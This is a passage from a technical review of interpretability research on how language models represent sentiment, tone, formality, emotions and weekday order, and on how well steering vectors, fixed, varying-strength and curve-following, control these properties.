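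The 76% figure depends on the baseline. If 55% of the reviews were positive, a model that always answered "positive" would score 55%, and only 7 of the 45 points above that baseline, or 16%, would have survived. The 76% also doesn't mean that three-quarters of sentiment lies along one line, because, as in the formality example, a cut-off can turn a partial loss of information into a total loss of correct answers, or hide the loss completely.

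Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the first principal component of the directions used in various sentiment tasks. They suspected that it could be split into more specific features. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. Neutral words have little of either component, so they don't lie between the positive and negative words, and the three groups span a plane. This resembles the V shape that others found for emotions. Patching a positive review with a negative one can't detect x, because x is the same in both.

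### Steering emotion and style

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) also steered properties closer to everyday tone in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. They computed vectors for sentiment from Yelp restaurant reviews, for six emotions from Reddit comments, and for Shakespearean against modern English from paired sentences. They added the vectors at three layers of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

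Automatic classifiers detected the intended sentiment or emotion in answers to 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a work of art. Answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, hardly changed. This lack of change is weak evidence about how the model represents joy, because a one-line factual answer can express little of it. The effect of a vector can therefore depend on the prompt even if the concept is perfectly linear.

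The sentiment vector also affected the subject matter. When Konen and colleagues steered the model towards positive sentiment and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, it wrote about a delicious breakfast and home-made meals. The vector was the difference between the average activations for positive and negative restaurant reviews, so the subtraction should have removed most of their common topic. But positive reviews probably praise the food more often than negative ones criticise it, which would leave some information about food in the vector. A vector that steers sentiment can therefore also contain information about topic.

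*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* followed up the emotion experiments with a study of human ratings, using an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3. The model answered 19 prompts while a vector for one of six target emotions was added at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 190 raters, all native English speakers, scored each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and comprehensibility.

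| Target emotion | Mean rating without steering | Mean rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the change for five of the six emotions. Comprehensibility did not fall much until a strength of about 0.15, but it dropped beyond that, so the largest effects came with text that was harder to understand. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then declined, so a poorly chosen strength can make a direction look less effective than it is.

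Steering didn't work for surprise, even though the researchers had 5,839 comments for it and only 814 for fear. They had merged GoEmotions' 27 labels into six groups, so the surprise group may have mixed reactions that don't share a direction, such as delight and alarm. Readers also disagreed about surprise much more than about the other emotions, so part of the problem may be that surprise is hard to recognise in writing.

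Steering towards anger also raised human ratings of disgust and sadness, and steering towards fear raised ratings of sadness. An automatic classifier's disgust score also rose, from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5, as steering towards anger got stronger. Its other scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed level or fell, but its scores had to add up to 1, which left less room for several to rise together. The human ratings are consistent with the vectors sharing an unpleasantness component, as the previous section's measurements would suggest. They could equally reflect how people read, since an angry complaint often sounds disgusted.

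### Formality and character traits

Formality has had less attention. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B towards formal or informal answers, and also steered other properties. They derived their vectors from 30 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained four example answers, which were formal in one prompt of the pair and informal in the other.

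Subtracting the formal vector made answers less formal than the model's usual ones, as one would expect if formality were a single dimension running from informal to formal. But even gentle steering in either direction made the text noticeably less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Steering towards Italian, French or Spanish at a similar strength reduced fluency much less. A strength that works for one property can therefore be wrong for another.

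Scalena and colleagues also steered towards informality and a particular language at once. To avoid steering too strongly, they set the strength at each token according to how much strong steering changed the model's next-word probabilities. The strength usually dropped after the first few words, once the answer had taken on the desired style. This method gave the best overall balance between control and fluency. The result shows that the vectors for informality and language can work together, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. It does not show that informality has one dimension, because the method used many vectors for informality, one for each attention head at each step of the answer.

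Persona vectors apply the difference-of-means method to character traits. Chen and colleagues developed the procedure, which needs only a plain-language description of the trait and automatically obtains activations with and without it (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait if further training has accidentally introduced it.

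Later researchers combined persona vectors for the Big Five personality traits, with two vectors per trait, one for each pole. If extraversion lay on one straight line through neutral, the vectors from neutral to each pole would point in opposite directions, and one vector would be enough. Comparing the two vectors would easily test this if the researchers computed both relative to neutral text. If they computed them by contrasting the poles with each other, the vectors would be opposites by construction.

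### When one vector fails

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, mostly about personality, opinions and behaviour, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the target trait. They added the difference-of-means vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the strength increased.

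The slope varied widely within every dataset. It was negative for some inputs (almost half in several datasets), meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The results also depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was option A or B. The training data had equal numbers of each, so any constant difference between the letters should have cancelled out of the average. The bias must therefore have come from something more complex, such as an interaction between the letters and the trait.

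*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes such failures to non-linear representations. Steering was more reliable where the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, and also where the two groups of activations separated well along the steering direction. The paper argues that if the differences point in many directions, a single straight line approximates the concept poorly.

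Sarcasm shows how this could happen. Suppose a text is sarcastic when its wording doesn't match the situation, and the model represents favourable wording as +1 and unfavourable wording as −1. Making a sincere remark sarcastic then changes the wording from −1 to +1 if the remark is about a flood, and from +1 to −1 if it is about a delightful party. If 60% of the training pairs describe bad situations and the rest describe good ones, the average change from sincere to sarcastic is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. Adding this vector makes the wording more favourable, which increases sarcasm for the 60% of inputs about bad situations and reduces it for the other 40%.

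But bad labels can produce the same numbers. Suppose the model has one sarcasm direction, the two examples in each pair differ by 2 along it, and annotators have swapped the labels of 40% of the pairs. The average difference is again 0.4. If the test set has the same share of swapped labels, the vector will appear to have the wrong effect on 40% of inputs, although it works on all of them. Mislabeling is a realistic worry for sarcasm, given how little Kang and Hovy's annotators agreed about it.

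The results can also depend on the layer. A model might represent wording and situation separately in an early layer and combine them into a single sarcasm feature later. Sarcasm would then appear non-linear when steering at the early layer and linear at the later one. An unsuitable steering strength can also give misleading results. If the preference for the target answer rises at first and then falls as the activations become unnatural, a straight line fitted to the whole range may have a slope near zero.

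Tan and colleagues list poor data, non-linear representation and a mixture of separate behaviours as possible explanations, but don't choose between them. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Poor data would explain this, but so would both models representing the same concepts non-linearly. Low agreement between pairs doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because it could result from wrong labels or from a small linear effect among a lot of unrelated variation.

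Changing the prompt is a stricter test of linearity. A short piece of any smooth curve looks straight, so a vector that works on prompts like its training data shows only that the concept is linear near those prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the altered ones, though less reliably in Qwen, and a few failed. Again, a failure might have a simple cause, such as instructions that already make the model as agreeable as it can be before an agreeableness vector is added.

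"Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models" has clearer evidence that more than one direction can produce the same effect. It compared vectors from seven types of training prompt for each target trait. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. They could still share a component that produces most of the effect. Subtracting that component and steering with the remainders would show whether the parts that differ also affect the trait.

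One way to separate the explanations is to correct the labels, tune the layer and strength, and then compute a separate vector for each kind of input. In the sarcasm example, the vectors from good and bad situations would point in opposite directions, and each would work only on the kind of situation it came from. If swapped labels were the problem, the vectors would point in similar directions once the labels were corrected. Du and colleagues, who also steered tone, designed their dataset for such comparisons. If the best vector changed direction gradually along a scale, the concept would probably lie on a curve, and steering would have to follow that curve.

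### One direction with a varying strength

A fixed vector can also fail because different inputs need different amounts of it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed at each layer but calculate the strength from the activation:

new h = h + (c · h + b)d

Here h is the activation, d is the steering direction, and the method learns the vector c and the number b from examples of the desired output. If c is zero, the method is ordinary steering with strength b. If c = −d and b = 0, it is ablation. If c = −d and b is some other number, every text's activation ends up at position b along d.

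Two of the invented sentences from the beginning, which scored 2.00 and 5.33 for formality, illustrate the difference. Adding 3 to both scores gives 5.00 and 8.33, which might make the formal sentence absurd. Setting both scores to 5 raises the casual sentence's by 3 and lowers the formal sentence's by only 0.33.

Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for five of the tasks. Both methods used the same directions.

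| Task | Fixed strength | Varying strength |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Grandiloquent wording | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 |

For sentiment and grandiloquence, the two tasks that most resemble tone, the differences were small compared with the variation between models, which was about 10 points, and a fixed strength was already good enough. For the other three tasks, the same directions worked far better with a varying strength, so their poor results with a fixed strength were not a sign that they needed more directions.

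The method could even make one part of an answer more positive and another part more negative using a single direction at each layer. This suggests that one direction can be used for both ends of the sentiment scale, at least well enough to control the output.

However, Hsu and colleagues also replaced the directions with random ones. With a fixed strength, these averaged 24 to 36% in the three larger models. With a learned, varying strength, they averaged 61 to 72%, compared with 84 to 88% for directions from a probe. The learned strengths evidently carried much of the information about the task, and later layers could use it regardless of the direction. Random directions were competitive on six of the tasks, including reasoning and translation, so successful steering on those tasks is weak evidence of where the model represents them. Sentiment and grandiloquence weren't among the six, which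 is better evidence that the direction matters for these two.

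## A controlled experiment on tone and sentiment

Du and colleagues wanted to know whether sentiment has the same direction in every tone. To separate tone from topic, they had GPT-4o write about the same events many times, changing only the tone or audience and whether the outcome was good or bad.

### One event, sixteen texts

Each event began as a neutral description with one good outcome and one bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote up both outcomes in four tones and for four audiences. The prompts defined formal as polished and precise, casual as conversational and relaxed, enthusiastic as energetic but factual, and restrained as understated and measured. The audiences were specialists, the general public, children and peers. In a pilot, texts for decision-makers tended to include risks and priorities that weren't part of the event, so the researchers replaced that audience with peers.

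After filtering, 221 of the 300 events had a complete set of 16 texts, for a total of 3,536. Most of the texts are one or two sentences long. One person correctly matched all 80 pairs of texts about the same event to the intended tones or audiences, and GPT-4o mini correctly matched 92.5 to 95% of pairs. The filtering included a check on usage, so the tones are probably more distinct in these texts than in ordinary writing.

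An enthusiastic text about a bad outcome is emphatic rather than cheerful. One such text calls a film festival "a letdown" and describes its audience as "really disappointed". The label "enthusiastic" therefore covers excitement in one text of a pair and strong disappointment in the other.

Du and colleagues ran the texts through instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 155 events to estimate directions, another 33 to choose the steering strength and a further 33 for testing.

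### The shared direction and what it leaves

For each event and each tone or audience, the sentiment delta is the activation for the good outcome minus the activation for the bad one:

Δ = h(good) − h(bad)

Adding up the deltas from all the training events, tones and audiences, and dividing the result by its length, gives a unit vector B, the shared sentiment direction. The residual is what remains of a delta after removing its projection onto B:

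R = Δ − (Δ · B)B

To see whether B works in every tone, Du and colleagues averaged the deltas for all the tones in the test events and compared the result with B. They did the same for the audiences. The median cosine across layers was between 0.953 and 0.975, depending on the model and on whether they averaged the activations of the tokens or used only the last token's. The average difference between good and bad therefore has almost the same direction in new events.

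B fits individual deltas much less well. Removing B left between 0.833 and 0.909 of a typical delta's length. By Pythagoras, B accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length, so a typical delta was 57 to 66 degrees from B. Random directions would be very close to 90 degrees from B, so B is clearly present in the individual deltas, but most of each delta lies in other directions.

### Why both figures can be right

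Du and colleagues point out that a cosine above 0.95 is compatible with a leftover above 80%, because the cosine describes averages and the leftover describes individual pairs. Averaging removes whatever is specific to each event.

The earlier formula for how well an average recovers a shared direction, √(s / (s + (1 − s)/n)), predicts how large the effect should be. Here s is the share of squared length along B and n is the number of independent examples. For Llama's last-token activations, s is 0.244. With 33 test events,

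√(0.244 / (0.244 + 0.756/33)) = 0.956

Du and colleagues measured 0.957 for tone. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases.

| Model and activation | Share along B (s) | Length left after removing B | Measured cosine for tone | Cosine from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, last token | 0.244 | 0.868 | 0.957 | 0.956 |
| Mistral, last token | 0.192 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
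| Gemma, last token | 0.301 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Llama, average of tokens | 0.188 | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.940 |
| Mistral, average of tokens | 0.180 | 0.904 | 0.965 | 0.937 |
| Gemma, average of tokens | 0.172 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.934 |

The formula assumes that the peculiar parts of different deltas are unrelated. The four tones of a single event don't meet this condition because they describe the same outcome, so n is 33, the number of events, rather than 132, the number of individual deltas in the average. With n = 132, the prediction for Llama would be 0.988.

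The measured cosines correspond to between 34 and 72 independent examples, which is reasonable if the four versions of an event share much, but not all, of their leftover. These numbers are rough because B is an estimate from 155 events. Allowing for that lowers Llama's predicted cosine from 0.956 to about 0.947.

Other work has found the same effect of averaging. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of an estimated concept direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples. The result covers differences of means and several kinds of probe. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering vectors estimated from 5 to 30 training examples varied widely from sample to sample, while repeated estimates from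 200 to 500 examples had cosines above 0.99.

So a model with only one straight sentiment direction, the same in every tone, could produce both of Du and colleagues' figures if each event also added something of its own. For example, a good outcome might involve clear communication for a restaurant booking and careful organisation for a school report, which would push the deltas in different directions. A large residual is therefore not, by itself, evidence that tone has many dimensions.

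Most of the residual could come from one dominant direction unrelated to tone. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) found that a single principal component accounted for more than 99% of the variance among emotionally neutral texts at the layers used in two Qwen2.5 models. In the smaller model, removing that component raised the cosine between an emotion-based valence direction and a sentiment direction from 0.08 to 0.72 on tweets. If Llama, Mistral or Gemma has a similar component, small accidental differences along it could explain much of the length left after removing B.

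### The part of the residual that depends on tone

Part of the residual does vary with tone. Du and colleagues calculated the average residual for each tone in the training events, then assigned each test residual to the tone with the nearest average. For comparison, they shuffled the tone labels within each event, which keeps the subject matter the same. With last-token activations, accuracy was 33 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Guessing among four tones would be right 25% of the time, so accuracy must have been well over 50%. With activations averaged across tokens, the margin was 11 to 22 points.

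This shows that the difference between good and bad depends on tone in a way that carries over to new events, but not that tone accounts for much of the residual. Suppose the residuals have an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and the average residuals for two tones are 0.17 apart. Assigning each residual to the nearer average would identify its tone correctly 80% of the time, although tone would account for less than 1% of the squared length. Du and colleagues don't report tone's share of the squared length for their data.

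The subtraction also affects what the residuals can reveal about tone. Suppose an event contributes a vector E to an activation, a good outcome adds P, a bad outcome subtracts P, and a tone adds T. For two texts in the same tone,

(E + P + T) − (E − P + T) = 2P

T cancels, whatever its size or number of dimensions. The residuals can therefore only contain the effects of tone on the sentiment difference, which statisticians call an interaction between tone and sentiment. If a tone only made the difference stronger or weaker along B, removing B would remove that effect too.

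Vocabulary alone could produce such an interaction. A formal pair might contrast "inadequate" with "timely", and a casual pair "confusing" with "clear". Both pairs contrast bad with good, but not in exactly the same way. Enthusiasm could also change which emotions are involved, since an enthusiastic pair contrasts excitement with disappointment and a restrained pair contrasts mild approval with mild reservations.

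### Reading the ranks

Du and colleagues then measured how the four average residuals for tone varied around their common average. One axis accounted for 76 to 82% of the variation, and two accounted for 92 to 95%. Four averages can vary around their common average in at most three dimensions, so a third axis accounted for the rest. The effective dimension is calculated from these shares and can range from 1 to 3 here.

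| Model | First axis | Second axis | Third axis | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 1.45 |
| Mistral | 76.8% | 15.8% | 7.4% | 1.61 |
| Gemma | 75.7% | 16.1% | 8.2% | 1.65 |

The effective dimensions are approximate because the published shares are medians across layers. The same calculation for audience gives 1.91 to 1.94, so the four audiences changed the sentiment difference in more varied ways than the four tones did.

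The choice of tones also affects these numbers. Du and colleagues chose two opposed pairs, formal against casual and enthusiastic against restrained. If the two contrasts were equally strong and at right angles, each would account for half of the variation and the effective dimension would be 2. Llama's first axis accounts for more than 80%, which could be because one contrast is about 2.5 times as large as the other, or because the two are equally large but overlap, with a cosine of about 0.73 between, for example, the casual and enthusiastic directions.

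Another measurement helps choose between these explanations. For each tone, Du and colleagues computed the direction from the average of the other three tones to that tone's average, once from the training events and once from the test events. They checked whether each training direction was closest to the test direction for the same tone. The median margin was 0.33 in Llama, 0.39 in Mistral and 0.43 in Gemma.

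If this margin is the cosine with the right match minus the cosine with the closest wrong one, it should be near zero when all four tones lie on one line, because at least two tones would then be on the same side of the centre and have the same direction. It should be near 1 when the two contrasts are at right angles, whatever their relative sizes. Two equally large, overlapping contrasts with the shares in the table would give margins of about 0.36, 0.46 and 0.49, before allowing for estimation error. The measured values are slightly lower and in the same order.

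So tone seems to change the sentiment difference along one main axis and a smaller second one. The main axis may run from formal and restrained to casual and enthusiastic, but Du and colleagues don't report where each tone falls on it.

Using different events for the two estimates was important because reusing the same events could make two tones look more alike than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) made a similar comparison for emotions in a speech model and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers. When directions were computed from separate halves of the ten speakers, the direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the two halves and 0.60 with the direction for surprise, so the two emotions were barely distinguishable.

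The ranks therefore show how tone changes sentiment, but not how many dimensions tone itself has. Researchers could study tone directly with the same dataset by averaging the good and bad versions of each text instead of subtracting one from the other. This would cancel most of the sentiment and keep the tone. Du and colleagues did this to obtain their steering vectors, but they don't report how many dimensions those vectors span.

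### Erasing the tone pattern

The four average residuals for tone define a three-dimensional subspace. Du and colleagues removed each test residual's projection onto this subspace and measured how much of the separation between tones remained. They averaged three measures: the distance between the tones' averages, the consistency of the two contrasts, and the accuracy of the nearest-average method.

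| Model | After erasing the tone subspace | After erasing a random subspace | After erasing a subspace from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 46% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral | 54% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma | 50% | 100% | 98% |

Erasing the tone subspace reduced the separation between tones much more than the separation between audiences, so the tone and audience subspaces carry at least partly different information.

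The random subspaces are a weak control because removing them should change very little. Three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions hold on average only 0.07% of a vector's squared length. Khan and colleagues measured this effect with seven-dimensional subspaces in two Qwen2.5 models. Removing a random subspace changed the activations' squared length by 0.77% in the smaller model and 0.35% in the larger one, while removing the emotion subspace changed it by 4.7% and 8.1%.

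On tweets, removing the emotion subspace lowered the models' accuracy at judging sentiment by 8.6 and 9.2 percentage points more than removing a random one did. When Khan and colleagues reduced the emotion removal to match the size of the random removal, these gaps shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. The smaller gap was distinguishable from zero in one of their two statistical analyses but not in the other. On film reviews, neither gap remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

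The subspaces from shuffled labels are a better control for Du and colleagues' experiment because they come from the same residuals. Erasing them removed only 2 to 3% of the separation, so the effect of the tone subspace must depend on the correct labels.

The half that remained is not evidence that tone has dimensions outside the subspace, because part of it could come from errors in estimating the subspace. The measure might also stay above zero even if all tone information were removed. If it used raw accuracy, for instance, a classifier whose accuracy fell from 60% to the guessing rate of 25% would still retain 42% of its original score.

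Du and colleagues edited stored differences between activations after the model had finished running, so their erasure, unlike Tigges and colleagues' ablation, didn't affect the model's computation. The erasure shows where the information about tone lies in those differences, but not whether the model uses it.

### Steering towards a tone

The generation experiment used different vectors. For each tone, Du and colleagues took the activation of each text in that tone, subtracted the average activation across all four tones for the same event and outcome, and averaged the results over events and outcomes. They then removed the component along B. These vectors contain the direct effect of tone, which cancels out of the sentiment deltas. The successful steering is therefore evidence about tone itself, but it doesn't confirm that the residual subspaces affect the model's writing.

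The experiment used only Llama. Each prompt described an event and its outcome and asked for one sentence in a particular tone, while the researchers added the vector for a different tone at layer 20. They set the strength to 50, which made the added vector about 0.78 times as long as the activation, a large change.

The researchers used 40 prompts for each of four changes: formal to casual, casual to formal, restrained to enthusiastic, and enthusiastic to restrained. They discarded eight prompts because the unsteered sentences weren't enthusiastic enough, which left 152. GPT-4o then compared each steered sentence with four alternatives in unlabeled pairs and chose the sentence in each pair that was closer to the target tone. Claude Sonnet 5 later judged the same pairs.

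| Alternative | GPT-4o: wins, ties, losses | Claude Sonnet 5: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 142, 9, 1 | 141, 11, 0 |
| Random direction | 142, 9, 1 | 143, 9, 0 |
| A wrong tone | 134, 6, 12 | 138, 8, 6 |
| The opposite tone | 146, 6, 0 | 147, 5, 0 |

The steered sentences won 92.8% of the 608 comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 93.6% with Claude. The comparisons aren't independent, because each steered sentence appears in four of them. The random direction had the same length, so the size of the change can't explain the result. With GPT-4o as judge, the steered sentences lost 12 comparisons against a wrong tone, and the target tone was restrained in nine of those. Restraint may overlap with other tones, either in the steered model or in the judge.

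A steered sentence can win a comparison without reaching the target tone. In one example, a sentence steered from formal to casual includes "it's been noticed that it's a bit disorganized", which mixes an impersonal construction with relaxed wording. It could win a comparison with a fully formal sentence without being especially casual.

GPT-4o classified 150 of the 152 steered sentences (98.7%) as keeping the right outcome. This agrees with the idea that tone can change without reversing sentiment. However, the prompt included the outcome and an instruction not to change it, which by itself strongly favored keeping it. Without a comparison against the same tone vectors with B left in, we can't tell whether removing B helped.

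This step may matter more when the training texts are less carefully matched. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) examined the overlap between a happiness axis and a politeness axis. Removing the politeness component raised the score for detecting happiness from 0.91 to 0.99 and lowered the score for detecting politeness from 0.79 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Du and colleagues also steered Llama from writing for specialists to writing for children, using 20 prompts. Claude chose the steered text over unsteered text in 18 cases and over randomly steered text in 19. Five of the 20 steered texts had visible formatting or wording faults, which suggests that the steering was close to the strongest Llama could undergo without its output breaking down.

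### Text written by a person

GPT-4o wrote the training texts and judged most of the results, so the directions might only capture tone as GPT-4o writes and judges it. To check this, one person wrote formal and casual versions of 20 outcomes from 10 new events. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the formal version was further towards the formal end of the formal–casual direction from layer 20 of Llama.

Random directions averaged 9.96 correct pairs out of 20, but about 1 in 220 (0.45%) got at least 18 right. If the pairs were independent, like coin tosses, only about 1 in 5,000 would. This is probably because the formal–casual differences point in similar directions, so a random direction that gets one pair right tends to get others right too. The result is modest additional evidence for a common formality direction, though it comes from one writer and 10 events.

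Du and colleagues also list a "usage-projected" control that got only 9 of the 20 pairs right, but they don't define it. If it is the same direction with the part in the tone subspace removed, the result would suggest that most of the information needed to recognise formality is in that subspace. The direct effect of tone and its effect on sentiment would then overlap, even though the two calculations isolate different things.

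### Related findings and remaining tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply. Khan and colleagues cite it in their literature review but don't test its claims. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) provides related evidence. For each concept, it estimated the direction that most increased the probability of related words in each of eight neutral contexts. The best direction varied substantially between contexts, and a direction from one context did not work equally well in others. This fits the idea that tone changes how a model handles sentiment, but the variation might come from how later layers respond to a concept rather than from how the model represents it.

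Du and colleagues have only one text for each combination of event, tone and outcome, so they can't separate the effect of an event in a particular tone from the wording of one text. A stronger replication would use several texts for each combination, written by different people, to show how much of the residual comes from the event, how much from tone and how much from wording. It would also need neutral texts, to show whether the formality scale bends, and more models than the three tested, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

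## Whether an ordered concept lies on a line, on a curve or in separate clusters

Formality has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say exactly where a model should place neutral prose. Weekdays, months, ages and character counts have a known order and spacing, so researchers have used them to study how models represent a scale. The early plots made the results look tidier than they are, because average activations can form a neat curve even if the model represents nothing between them.

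### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping dictionary entries with high cosine similarity from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the principal axes of the result. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn many entries spaced around a circle, each similar to its neighbours, because describing the circle with only two entries would require both to be active for almost every point, and training penalises each active entry.

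Days and months formed circles in calendar order in both models. The circle usually appeared on the second and third axes. The first axis measured how strongly the group was active. The circle's radius changes with that strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them arithmetic prompts to complete, such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is".

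| Model | Weekday sums correct | Month sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday sums and 12 month sums right. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the sums, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to turn the activation at the day's token into a point on a circle,

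(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token.

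Engels and colleagues also tested points across the plane, including some where no weekday lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports the idea that the whole plane matters, not just one direction within it.

The researchers' first plots showed the days of the week in a circle, with nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, but the researchers didn't test whether these small shifts affected the model's output.

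### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per answer, then drew a smooth curve through the points in order. They also moved activations through the gaps between points and recorded what the model predicted.

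They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each question produces a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other words. Llama gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours, so the average outputs for the seven days also form a loop. To compare two lists p and q, Wurgaft and colleagues used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

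which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common.

Distances along the activation curve correlated more strongly with distances along the output curve than straight-line distances between activations did. The table gives these correlations. It also shows how far the outputs deviated from the natural output curve when the researchers steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. The steering figures are best compared within a row because the four concepts have different numbers of possible answers.

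| Concept | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along a straight line tended to make it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

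These jumps suggest that the weekdays occupy more than two dimensions at this layer. If the weekdays lay on a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday would lie between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model scored each day by a dot product with that day's direction, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20 at the midpoint, and Monday and Thursday only 0.05. If every day instead had its own perpendicular direction, Monday and Thursday would each score 0.5, and Tuesday and Wednesday would score zero. The jumps look more like this second case. Similarly, if straight-line steering from casual to formal skips neutral prose, neutral prose may have a direction of its own.

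Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path through the natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path they found, compared with 42% for a straight path. For ages, the activation curve accounted for only 47% and the straight path for 24%, so the match between the two curves is far from exact.

They extended the method to two dimensions by giving the model long sequences in which arbitrary words stood for the squares of a grid. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged. If formality and warmth formed a similar surface, a researcher could adjust either without changing the other, even if the surface were curved.

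However, the answers in these tasks were days, letters or ages, whose order the researchers already knew. Wurgaft and colleagues say that more abstract concepts, such as sycophancy and persuasion, still need testing. Tone presents the same difficulty because it is a property of a whole passage, and its value can't be determined from any single next word.

### Seven states in a circle

A smooth curve can be drawn through a model's representations of the seven weekdays even if the model never uses the points in between. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested those points directly and concluded that weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring.

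They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and moved the weekday's activation around the fitted ring in equal steps at layer 2. A step near a weekday had little effect on the later layers or the output, but a step between weekdays had a much larger effect, so the output changed in stages.

To measure this more exactly, they calculated how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation seven-eighths of the way through the model. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was at points between weekdays than at the weekdays themselves, so a value of 1 means no difference.

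| Model | Change along the ring | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

A map of the combined measure for Llama had seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each weekday. Gupta and colleagues call these regions spokes because they stretched inwards and outwards from the ring. The contrast along the ring was large in Llama and Mistral, but the combined measure differed by only 12% in Llama and 30% in Mistral, and GPT-2 XL showed little of the pattern. Part of the effect came from the probabilities of the weekday words themselves, since excluding those words from the output weakened the seven-part pattern but didn't remove it.

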